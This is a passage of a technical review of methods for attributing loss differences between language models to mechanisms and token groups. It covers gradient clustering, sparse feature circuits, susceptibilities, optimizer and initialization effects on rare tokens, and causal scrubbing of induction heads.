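Michaud et al. applied QDG to what was then the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. They used 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set, all with a loss under 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave each a probability above 0.90. They chose low-loss tokens because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and because they expected these tokens to depend on fewer quanta. They grouped the tokens into 400 clusters, with an average of 25 tokens each.

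Many of the clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, the tokens were different numbers, but the model predicted each by continuing a numerical sequence. A second run used TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. One of its clusters was "time" after "Once upon a", and another was nouns that the story had already mentioned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that the groups often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret.

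Most of the Pythia clusters contain a single output token. Michaud and colleagues inspected them and report that the model usually predicts that token for a consistent reason. But gradients favor such clusters whatever the mechanism. Let $h$ be the final list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and let $u_v$ be the vector whose dot product with $h$ gives the logit of token $v$. Then

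$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h} = \sum_v q(v)\,u_v - u_{x_i},$$

where $q(v)$ is the probability of $v$ and $x_i$ is the token that came next. The gradient for every earlier layer comes from passing this signal backwards through the model. Two positions with the same next token therefore start from similar signals, even if the model reached its predictions in different ways. The researchers left out the gradients of the token vectors themselves, partly because these may reflect inputs and outputs more than computation, but the signal still passes through all the other layers.

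In early experiments, QDG had trouble grouping copied tokens, possibly because induction heads help predict thousands of different tokens, and the gradients on those tokens start from different signals. Michaud and colleagues then excluded every token that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, since such tokens were common and might have interfered with finding other skills. The published clusters therefore cannot show whether QDG would have found induction heads, the mechanism with the best-documented fingerprint.

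### How little the cluster sizes show

If the frequencies of the quanta that text requires follow a power law, cluster sizes might follow it too. Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that cluster size should be proportional to rank raised to a power of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues varied the number of clusters, plotted size against rank for each number, and fitted a line to the upper edge of all the curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was about −1.24.

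They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two numbers agree. But the range from −1.04 to −1.44 corresponds to values of $\alpha$, the theory's exponent for excess loss, between 0.04 and 0.44. Doubling the number of quanta would cut the excess loss by 3% at the lowest value and by 26% at the highest. The measurement is a very weak test of the theory because it is consistent with both.

The researchers also tested QDG on their parity problem, where they had set the true slope to −1.4. QDG gave a slope of about −1.1, an error nearly twice the difference between −1.24 and −1.08. The clusters at high ranks also contain few tokens, since the thousandth-largest cluster in a set of 10,000 tokens can have at most ten.

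A slope near −1 could arise even without quanta, because word frequencies in ordinary text fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. If most clusters consist of one output token, their sizes could partly reflect how common those tokens are. The sample also excludes copied tokens and all tokens that the model predicted poorly, so its clusters may not follow the same distribution as the skills needed to predict text in general.

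### From clusters to a gap between two models

QDG groups tokens by how only one model predicts them, so splitting a loss gap between two models takes a further step: treating each cluster as a slice and averaging the token-level gaps within it. Only the losses have to come from both models, so B can have a different architecture from A.

The gradients should come from the model that is likely to have the mechanism. If only B can continue number sequences, A's gradients on those tokens won't reflect a shared mechanism. But keeping only the tokens that B predicts well would bias the result. If B's loss is below 0.1 nats on every token, A's loss minus B's can't be lower than −0.1, because A's loss can't be negative. B would then seem at least as good as A on almost every token. The filter would also remove informative cases like the first "Mrs Potter", where copying made the prediction worse.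 A third model could select the tokens instead.

Clusters of 25 tokens are also too small for most comparisons. If the gaps within a cluster have a standard deviation of 1 nat, their mean has a standard error of 0.2 nats, several times the average gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Assigning many more tokens to the existing clusters and measuring the gaps only on the new tokens would reduce this error. It would also avoid evaluating a cluster on the tokens that defined it.

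### Circuits behind the clusters

Spectral clustering puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if no token were polygenic. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) examined the clusters and found that a single cluster can combine several mechanisms.

They used the same model, here called Pythia-70M because the parameter count includes its token vectors. They clustered tokens by their gradients, by the model's internal activity, and by how much each part of that activity contributed to the prediction. For gradients, they increased the sample to 100,000 tokens. Comparing every pair of gradients would have taken too much computation, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and used k-means, a simpler clustering method. They too left out tokens that complete a repeated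 pair.

To find the circuit behind a cluster, they first trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the loss on the cluster's tokens, and kept the features with the largest effects. This estimate is also first-order, but for changes to the model's activity instead of its weights.

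The pipeline produced circuits for thousands of clusters. One cluster contains continuations of numbered lists, such as the "4" in "A3 … A4". Some features in its circuit make the successors of many numbers and letters more likely. Others are narrow induction features, which respond only to particular tokens, such as a "3" that followed the same word earlier. So a cluster that appears to be about counting also depends on a form of induction, even though the researchers had excluded literal copying.

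In another cluster, the next token is always "to" before a verb. The model has one set of features for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects, as in "They asked us to". Both sets affect the output, through pathways that do not fully merge. If a second model did better on this cluster, the average loss difference would not show which pathway had improved, but splitting the cluster by sentence type would.

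These findings are mostly qualitative. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such clusters and circuits an open problem, and the autoencoders miss 1 to 15% of the variance in the model's activity.

Another way to allow for several mechanisms is to write each gradient as a sum of a few recurring patterns. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) does this for training documents instead of single tokens, using a dictionary of 500 patterns. It gives each pattern a coherence score, which is high if the documents that use the pattern have similar gradients. Only five patterns scored above 0.5, including simple arithmetic (0.64) and grammar editing (0.67), while 457 scored below 0.1. The method clearly identifies a few formulaic tasks, but most of its patterns are hard to interpret as a shared computation.

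### Loss changes along training directions

Tokens that depend on the same new skill should improve at the same time, so *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) groups tokens by how their losses change during training. Loss curves alone may not separate the skills, because a token may need several and different skills may develop together. The paper therefore also splits each token's loss change by the direction in which the weights moved.

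Their method, POLCA, extends the first-order approximation. Between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$, the change in a token's loss is approximately

$$\ell_i(\theta_{t+1}) - \ell_i(\theta_t) \approx \sum_{b}\,\big(b\cdot g_i(\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big),$$

where each $b$ is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. Each term multiplies how sensitive the token's loss is to movement along $b$ by how far the weights moved that way. Adding up the terms for one direction over training gives a loss curve for that token and direction. Because POLCA recomputes the gradients at frequent checkpoints, it avoids applying one gradient to a long stretch of training.

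An earlier method, Loss Change Allocation, used individual weights as directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead chose directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, and added a second-order term to account for the curvature. They clustered tokens separately for each direction, so the same token can belong to several clusters.

They first trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers, and followed 5,000 digits of the answers. Some digits require carrying from the column to the right. The question was whether any clustering would isolate those digits without knowing about carrying:

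| Tokens grouped by | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss change along single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, directions of sharp curvature | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A late breakthrough is a sharp turn in a cluster's curve after step 1,000, when the average loss is nearly flat. Grouping the digits by their loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they involved a carry. With random digits, the units column carries in 45% of sums, so a cluster with 51% carries is only slightly above chance.

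The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because the table reports its best cluster from many directions, whereas the loss curves give only one clustering. The researchers also tuned the clustering settings on this task. In the control, random directions still produced a cluster with 90% carries, so most of the improvement on that measure doesn't require well-chosen directions. Finding the late breakthroughs does require them, since random directions revealed almost none.

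Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They discarded four directions along which the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contains "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from the loss on similar phrases, such as list items. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only a relatively simple skill, completing multi-token nouns.

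Unlike QDG, POLCA splits a loss gap, but only between checkpoints of one training run. Its terms may also miss part of the gap, since the addition model's weights can move in 9 million independent directions and POLCA follows at most 50. Before clustering, the researchers remove tokens whose loss rises along the direction over the whole of training. In the Wikipedia model this removed 53% of tokens on average, and with them any lasting increase in loss that a mechanism causes. The experiments also don't test the directions by intervening, for instance by undoing the movement along one and checking whether the model gets worse on its cluster.

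### Susceptibilities

A gradient describes the loss at one exact setting of the weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a token's loss varies over a small region around that setting, one attention head at a time. For each head, they take a random walk through nearby values of its weights, hold all other weights fixed, and make steps that raise the average loss less likely. The susceptibility of head $C$ to token $y$ after text $x$ is

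$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\,\big].$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained weights, $w$ is the weights at a point on the walk, $L$ is the average loss and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token. A negative value means that when damage to the head raises the average loss, it raises this token's loss more. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it. But the formula subtracts the average loss, so the values average to zero over ordinary text. A token can therefore get a positive value just because it depends on the head less than most tokens.

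Each token has a list with one number per head, and tokens with similar lists presumably depend on the heads in similar ways. Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these lists, separately for each layer, in a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. The first component was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second distinguished the heads of the induction circuit, which earlier ablations had identified, from the other heads. It also separated tokens that complete rare repeated pairs from word endings. The same split between heads appeared in all four training runs.

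This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about mechanisms, because the analysis used no information about which heads belonged together. However, the component that identifies the induction circuit explains only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Without the earlier ablations, it might have been hard to tell that such a small component mattered. Susceptibilities also correlate very little with token losses or with the loss changes that ablation causes, so they provide information that a table of losses lacks, but they don't measure how much of a loss gap a mechanism explains.

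The token map in *Embryology of a Language Model* uses the same measurements. Besides the repeated pairs, it shows a group of spaces and line breaks that forms during training. The paper interprets this group as a sign of a structure for counting spaces, so the grouping may have revealed a mechanism that nobody had noticed before.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M with 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They removed the component common to all heads and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. Starting from a random token, their algorithm looks for a surrounding group with many links inside it and few leading out, removes it and starts again. It found 510 clusters and left tokens in the dense middle of the network unassigned.

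Gordon and colleagues compare their clusters with those from QDG, which mostly contain one output token. In Gordon and colleagues' clusters, the same token often appears in different clusters according to its role. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis are in different clusters, as are the opening brackets in "f(x)" and in "(a)" before an answer option. Different tokens with the same role can also share a cluster, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The clusters therefore depend less on the identity of the output token than QDG's do. They still may not correspond to separate mechanisms, because the text around an asterisk in algebra is also very different from the text around one used for emphasis, and the researchers didn't run ablations to check.

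A language model wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens. About half of the clusters (259 of 510) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M, which suggests that the two methods find some of the same structure. However, the comparison is between different models, and a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster.

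The clusters also persist in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the network of neighbours using models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster were still linked to each other far more than random sets of tokens. Clustering tokens from scratch in these models gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models.

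Because of this persistence, one could analyze the loss gap between two larger Pythia models by averaging it within each cluster from Pythia-14M. The larger models' losses would then have no influence on how the tokens are grouped. This would work best for skills that all three models have to some degree. If only the largest model has a skill, the tokens that depend on it may be scattered across many of Pythia-14M's clusters, or belong to none.

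## How training choices change loss on rare and difficult tokens

Two models with the same architecture could in principle compute the same things, so if one predicts rare words better, the difference must come from how training set their weights. Researchers have compared such pairs after changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the weight decay or the size of the starting weights. Most of these comparisons group tokens by how often they occur or how hard they are to predict. This grouping doesn't require a hypothesis about mechanisms, but that makes the results harder to interpret.

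### Adam and gradient descent by token frequency

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, averaged over a batch of text. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients. Language models usually train much faster with Adam. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) examines which tokens account for the difference.

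They trained GPT2-Small on WikiText-103 with each optimizer. They then sorted the vocabulary by frequency and split it into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text, so the overall loss is the plain average of the ten group losses. The groups contain very different numbers of vocabulary entries. If the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, the top group has one or two entries and the bottom group has about 34,000 of the 50,608.

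Adam lowered the loss in every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens. After 15,000 updates, SGD's mean loss on the rarest tenth of the text was still higher than before training. Learning token frequencies alone can raise this loss. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so its loss is 10.8 nats. A model that has learned only how often each token occurs would have a mean loss of about 12.7 nats on the rarest tenth, given the same $1/k$ frequencies. The validation loss showed the same separation between groups.

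The proposed mechanism starts from the last layer, which has a separate list of weights $w_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives the right token a probability of $p$, the gradient for that list has a size of roughly

$$\|\nabla_{w_k} L\| \approx (1-p)\,\pi_k\,\|\bar{x}^k\|,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the token's frequency and $\bar{x}^k$ is the average input to the last layer when token $k$ comes next. A token that is 1,000 times rarer therefore has a gradient about 1,000 times smaller. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy problem that has one weight per token. With a step size of $\alpha$, gradient descent leaves a fraction

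$$(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t$$

of the distance to the solution after $t$ updates. A step size above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common token, would make training unstable. At that limit, the most common token needs a single update, but a token 1,000 times rarer still has 37% of the distance left after 1,000 updates. Adam's division largely cancels $\pi_k$, so rare and common tokens progress at similar speeds.

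### The same pattern with nothing to compute

Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the pattern in image classifiers. They added 10,240 new labels to a set of handwritten digits with ten common labels, and gave each new label five images marked with a small barcode. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the images with rare labels, which made up half the data. Both optimizers learned the barcoded images within 200 updates when trained on those alone, so the barcodes were not the difficulty.

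Their experiment with random labels matters more for interpreting token losses. They trained a linear model on random inputs and unrelated labels, some far more common than others. The model could only memorise the examples, yet gradient descent was again slower than Adam on the rare labels. So a loss gap that grows as tokens get rarer can arise even when there is no skill to learn.

However, gradient descent learned rare and common labels equally fast when the inputs had almost no overlap, so rarity alone isn't enough to slow it. In another experiment, multiplying the loss on each label by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ consistently improved SGD, which supports the idea that it was making too little progress on rare labels.

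### Batch size

If SGD just needs more updates for rare tokens, smaller batches should help, because the model then gets more updates from the same amount of text. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with several batch sizes. SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients) matched Adam when batches were small and tuning was careful, but fell behind as batches grew.

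In longer runs of models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SGD even overtook Adam. Those runs used 16,384 tokens per update, compared with 524,288 in the GPT2-Small experiment, so the same amount of text gave 32 times as many updates. The toy problem can explain why this helps SGD, but not why SGD would overtake Adam. Srećković and colleagues say that no earlier explanation, including token frequency, directly accounts for this.

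Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, also varied the data. Adam kept its advantage on human DNA, where the vocabulary has only five symbols with nearly equal frequencies. On a large image collection with very unequal label frequencies, the advantage could nearly vanish or reverse. When they replaced the attention layers of a small language model with gated convolutions, SGD's final loss was about 10% higher than Adam's, compared with 8% in the transformer. Across their experiments, larger batches moved the advantage from SGD towards Adam, but the batch size at which the two were equal depended on the data and the architecture.

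Grouping tokens by frequency shows where SGD falls behind when training on text with large batches, but it doesn't show that rarity causes the whole gap. Models tend to learn rare tokens later, so an optimizer that was slower for some other reason could also fall furthest behind on them.

### Weight decay and memorised reviews

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using five random seeds for each amount of weight decay. They compared the ordinary mean loss with a token-balanced loss, which averages first within each vocabulary entry and then across entries:

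$$L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,x_i=v}\ell_i .$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs as the next token. A token that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 50,000 times. At the end of training, the losses in nats were:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
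| Token-balanced loss | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |

The highest weight decay raised the mean loss by 0.017 nats and the token-balanced loss by 0.097 nats, nearly six times as much. When Pinto and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency, the loss rose a lot on the rarest tokens and hardly changed on the most common ones. Rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary but a small part of this text, so little of the damage shows in the mean. Even so, the 0.017-nat increase is a third of the starting loss.

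These losses were measured on the training text, which the models had mostly memorised. With 64 sequences per update, 10,000 updates amount to about 26 passes through the main dataset of 25,000 reviews. A mean loss of 0.051 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 per token, which no model could achieve on new reviews. The experiment is good evidence that weight decay makes rare tokens harder to memorise, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way is worse at predicting rare words in new text, where less memorisation might help.

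Pinto and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the pattern. They use a simplified model that can choose any internal representation for each context, with a penalty $\lambda$ on both the representations and the output weights. With $N$ training examples, the best solution ignores token $k$ completely if

$$n_k \le \lambda^2 N^2\,\frac{V-1}{V}.$$

Raising a token's probability requires larger weights, and for a very rare token this improves the average loss too little to outweigh the penalty on larger weights. Doubling $\lambda$ quadruples the number of times a token must occur for the improvement to outweigh the penalty. The theory applies only loosely to the experiments, which used a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. But its simplified model doesn't process context, so the higher losses it predicts on rare tokens don't depend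 on a change in how context is processed.

A larger vocabulary can lower a model's average loss while raising its loss on rare words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models with 85 and 450 million parameters using vocabularies of different sizes. Larger vocabularies lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The average still fell because frequent words account for most of it.

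### Muon and rare associations

Muon is a newer optimizer that rescales updates to whole weight matrices instead of single weights. The gradient of a matrix, averaged over recent steps, can be factored as $G = USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ gives the strength of each direction. Muon updates the weights along $UV^\top$, which gives every direction the same strength.

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Muon helps models learn rare facts. If a matrix links subjects to facts about them, each link adds its own direction to the gradient, with a strength that depends on how often the fact occurs. Muon removes these differences in strength. Adam rescales each weight separately, so when a common fact and a rare one share weights, the common fact can determine most of the update. They prove that in a one-layer model,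 Muon learns all facts almost equally well, while how evenly Adam learns them depends on how much the facts' representations overlap.

To find out which parts of a transformer benefit, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text and used Muon for some of its matrices and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 updates, the validation losses were:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss (nats) | Part of the full gain |
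|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Queries and keys | 3.893 | 9% |
| Values and attention outputs | 3.764 | 45% |
| Values, attention outputs and MLPs | 3.586 | 94% |
| All attention matrices and MLPs | 3.565 | 100% |

The gains from using Muon on different matrices overlap. Using Muon for only the first MLP matrix lowered the loss by 0.21 nats, and for only the second by 0.22. With the gains from the two groups of attention matrices, these add up to 0.62 nats, more than the full gain of 0.36. The results still show that queries and keys, which determine where heads attend, contribute little to Muon's advantage. Earlier work suggests that the other matrices store associations, which fits the explanation.

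In a different experiment, on rare facts, the researchers trained models to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. They measured how often the first token of the answer was right. SGD, Adam and Muon were all nearly perfect on the most common people. On the rarest, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam.

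Neither experiment shows how much of the 0.36 nats falls on rare facts in web text. Grouping the validation tokens by frequency would only partly answer this, because a rare fact can end in a common word, such as the name of an obscure person's well-known employer. Grouping them by how often the whole fact occurs in the training data would be more suitable.

### Small initialization and the symmetric probability gap

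Another training choice is the size of the random initial weights. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) draws each weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the matrix, and compares the usual $\gamma = 0.5$ with $\gamma = 1$. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, raising $\gamma$ to 1 reduces the standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.0005.

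Small initialization lowered validation loss by about 0.05 nats in a 0.1-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Hang and colleagues attribute the difference to two parts of the architecture that partly cancel the benefit in larger models. Changing both parts helped the model with small initialization much more than the one with standard initialization. The effects they report add up to an advantage of about 0.08 nats for small initialization at 1.5 billion parameters.

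They then compared the two kinds of model on 4 billion validation tokens, using a symmetric probability gap:

$$\Delta^{\text{sym}} p = \frac{2\,(p_{\text{small}} - p_{\text{standard}})}{p_{\text{small}} + p_{\text{standard}}}.$$

Both probabilities are for the token that actually came next. Hang and colleagues use this measure because raw loss differences depend strongly on how difficult a token is. However, dividing the top and bottom by $p_{\text{standard}}$ shows that it depends only on the token-level gap $\Delta = \ln(p_{\text{small}}/p_{\text{standard}})$:

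$$\Delta^{\text{sym}} p = 2\tanh(\Delta/2).$$

The measure limits the influence of very large loss gaps. A gap of 0.1 nats gives 0.10, a gap of 1 gives 0.92, and a gap of 6 gives 1.99, just below the maximum of 2. But it doesn't adjust for difficulty any more than the loss gap does. An increase in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 gives 0.67, and so does an increase from 0.4 to 0.8.

This limit can change the sign of an average. Suppose small initialization lowers the loss by 0.2 nats on nine tokens and raises it by 2 nats on a tenth. The mean loss is then 0.02 nats higher, but the mean symmetric gap is +0.03, which makes small initialization look better. For the same reason, slices' symmetric gaps don't add up to the overall loss gap, so they can't be used to calculate a slice's share of it. Medians are safer because the formula keeps the tokens in the same order.

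Small initialization barely changed or slightly raised the loss on most tokens, but greatly reduced it on a minority. The reduction was largest on moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller on the hardest ones.

### Sorting tokens by difficulty

Hang and colleagues define a token's difficulty as the average of the two models' losses on it, and sort the tokens into ten equal bins. Using only one model's loss would bias the comparison. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, have losses of 4 and 2 nats on one token, and 2 and 4 nats on another. If we sort by A's loss, B seems 2 nats better on the hard token and 2 nats worse on the easy one. Sorting by B's loss reverses the result. The average loss is 3 nats for both tokens, so sorting by the average puts them in the same bin, where the mean gap is zero.

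The general rule is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\ell^A-\ell^B,\ \frac{\ell^A+\ell^B}{2}\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\ell^A)-\operatorname{Var}(\ell^B)}{2}.$$

Sorting tokens by the average of the two models' losses removes the bias only if both models' losses vary by the same amount. Measuring difficulty with a third model would avoid using the same losses to sort the tokens and to compare the models. Li and Merrill's regression also uses the average of two losses, so it can be biased in the same way.

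Hang and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that small initialization improves reasoning and the use of context. They argue that tokens of intermediate difficulty need both, while the hardest are mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model can predict. In one example of a short derivation about a quadratic function, predictions clearly improve for the tokens that follow from earlier steps.

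But we would expect a similar peak from almost any general improvement. Suppose a better model raises the logit of every correct token by 0.1. The loss falls by only 0.001 nats where the probability was already 0.99, by 0.049 where it was 0.5, and by 0.099 where it was 0.01. Gains therefore rise with difficulty even though the logit increase is the same everywhere. The hardest bin also contains many tokens that were simply unlikely, and we have no reason to expect a better model to give those a higher probability.

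The benchmark gains were not specific to reasoning either. At 1.5 billion parameters, small initialization raised the score on school maths problems from 2.7 to 7.6 and on trivia questions from 8.8 to 13.0. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose only from 28.2 to 29.5.

### Separating frequency from context

Frequency, difficulty and the need for context overlap heavily in ordinary text. A model without induction heads would have a high loss on rare names even when they recur, and so would a model whose optimizer has made little progress on rare tokens. A slice of rare tokens can't distinguish the two, but a few more slices can:

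| Slice | B's optimizer learns rare tokens faster | B copies better |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token, first mention | better | about the same |
| Rare token that completes a repeated pair | better | better |
| Common token that completes a rare repeated pair | about the same | better |

None of the frequency comparisons above makes this split. The split would be especially useful for comparing Adam with SGD, because SGD might delay the formation of induction heads as well as slow the learning of rare tokens.

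Two models can also differ on rare tokens just because one has made more progress overall. Comparing them at the same average loss, instead of after the same number of updates, would remove much of this effect. Hang and colleagues estimate that small initialization helps as much as making a standard model about 79% larger. Comparing a small-initialization model with the larger standard model token by token would test whether small initialization improves particular predictions or has the same effect as increasing model size.

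## Testing whether a proposed mechanism causes the token gains

Grouping tokens by frequency and repetition can rule out some explanations of a loss gap, but two models may differ in several ways that affect the same tokens. To show that a mechanism causes a gain, researchers have to disrupt it and see whether the gain disappears. Olsson and colleagues did this by removing whole attention heads, which can show that a head matters but not how it works. A stricter test keeps only the parts of the model's computation that matter according to the explanation and replaces the rest.

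### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns an explanation into a set of interventions on a model's activations, the numbers that its parts output. If an explanation names everything that matters for a behaviour, changing everything else should leave the behaviour intact. The test has four steps:

1. Write the model as a graph of computations, detailed enough that each claim in the explanation refers to a separate part.
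2. Where the explanation treats an input to some part as irrelevant, replace it with the activation from a randomly chosen other text.
3. Where a part supposedly represents some feature, replace its activation with one from another text that has the same value of that feature.
4. Make all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

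Replacing an activation with one from another text removes its information about the right answer but keeps its value normal. Setting the activation to zero or to its average would be simpler, but the model may never produce such a value in normal use, so the loss could rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The researchers applied this to the two induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used passages of web text and kept only predictions made from tokens after which copying tends to help. To find these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One used only $p$, the frequency with which token B follows token A in general. The other adjusted this for the passage:

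$$P(B \mid A) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\,(m-n)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log odds into a probability, $m$ is the number of times A was followed by B earlier in the passage, $n is the number of times it was followed by something else, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. They kept token A if the second predictor's average loss after A was lower by more than a small threshold. This rule depends only on the current token, not the next one, so the test set includes places where copying gives the wrong answer.

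On these predictions the model's mean loss was 0.160. When the induction heads received another text, it rose to 0.213. The fraction of this advantage that survives scrubbing is

$$R = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

### What the failed hypotheses revealed

The first hypothesis was the textbook circuit. An induction head's query and value come directly from the token at the relevant position, and its key comes only from the previous-token head, which reads only the position before. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together:

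| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also runs four first-layer heads normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
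| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook circuit preserves only about a third of what the induction heads contribute on these tokens. Its least accurate claim is about the query. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current position, which changes the token's representation in a predictable way before the induction head uses it. Including three tokens improves the result, which suggests that the induction head matches longer sequences, such as both " D" and "urs" in "Dursley", as well as single tokens.

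Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, a pattern that averaging their attention over many texts had hidden. Their attention varies from text to text, but every copy enters the first layer with the same embedding, so their output is almost the same as if they attended only to the current position. The previous-token head also sometimes attends elsewhere. At "ve" in "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

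In every row, the joint figure is within two points of the product of the three separate figures (for the textbook circuit, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 = 0.36$). The errors therefore compound, and testing claims one at a time makes an explanation look better than it is.

The highest-scoring hypothesis isn't necessarily the best explanation either. The fourth hypothesis scores 91% partly because it lets four heads run normally without specifying what they compute. A hypothesis that treated everything as relevant would score 100%.

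One author later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. They suggested also judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as telling apart two mechanisms a model uses.

### Token errors that cancel

A high recovery score can also conceal errors on individual tokens, because it compares only mean losses. The blog post *interpretability science* raises this problem and likens it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total differs from the pattern in its parts. With invented losses:

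| Token | Original model | Induction heads given another text | Scrubbed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leys", completing a repeated "Dursleys" | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| " Potter", after " Mrs" | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The overall recovery is 100%, but the scrubbed model recovers only 50% of the gain on "leys" and 0% of the harm on " Potter". The scrubbed losses are off by an average of 1 nat per token, twice the mean advantage that the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

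Redwood Research describes a related weakness that can arise when other parts of a model suppress copying where it would be wrong. Where copying is right, these parts only make predictions worse, so an explanation that leaves them out can score too well.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that a good average score can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. They tested proposed circuits for sentences with two names, in which GPT-2 small should predict the name that has appeared only once. With the rest of the model set to average activations, four circuits made the same choice as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The best-known circuit preserved 95.6% of the model's average preference for the right name but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors.

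The model errs on fewer than 1% of such prompts, so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of its errors with little effect on the average. Errors are also often close calls that small disturbances can flip, but Zhang and colleagues still found a difference when they compared right and wrong answers that were equally close. Adding 63 head-position combinations to the best-known circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. Much of what the circuit lacked was therefore identifiable computation rather than noise.

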